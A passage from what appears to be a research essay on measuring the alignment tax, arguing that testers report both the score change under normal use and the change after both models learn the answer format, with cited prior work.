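One objection to the fourth step is that it leaves out a real benefit of tuning. A base model is less useful if it needs five solved examples or a set of trained vectors, but the estimate supplies these without counting the need for them against the model. Askell and colleagues similarly suggested that a model's dependence on formatting might itself count as an alignment problem.

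The objection is a good reason not to report the equalised score alone, but testers can report two figures: the change in score when the models are used normally, and the change after both have learned the format. For the first invented example, these would be +4.4 and −3.7. The tuned model is more useful on this test as it stands, but it has less knowledge. A developer who could keep the better binding without losing the knowledge would have a better model than either.

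The two figures help with different decisions. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would encourage people to use more capable, unaligned models. Someone choosing between two finished models will mostly care about the first figure, but a researcher trying to make alignment training less damaging needs the second, because it shows whether there is lost capability to recover.

The second figure can also be wrong, because teaching the format can harm the tuned model, as Chang and colleagues' practice data did. A tester who used the lower score would overestimate the alignment tax. If the tuned model scores lower after being taught the format than before, the tester should use a lighter teaching method or keep the original score.
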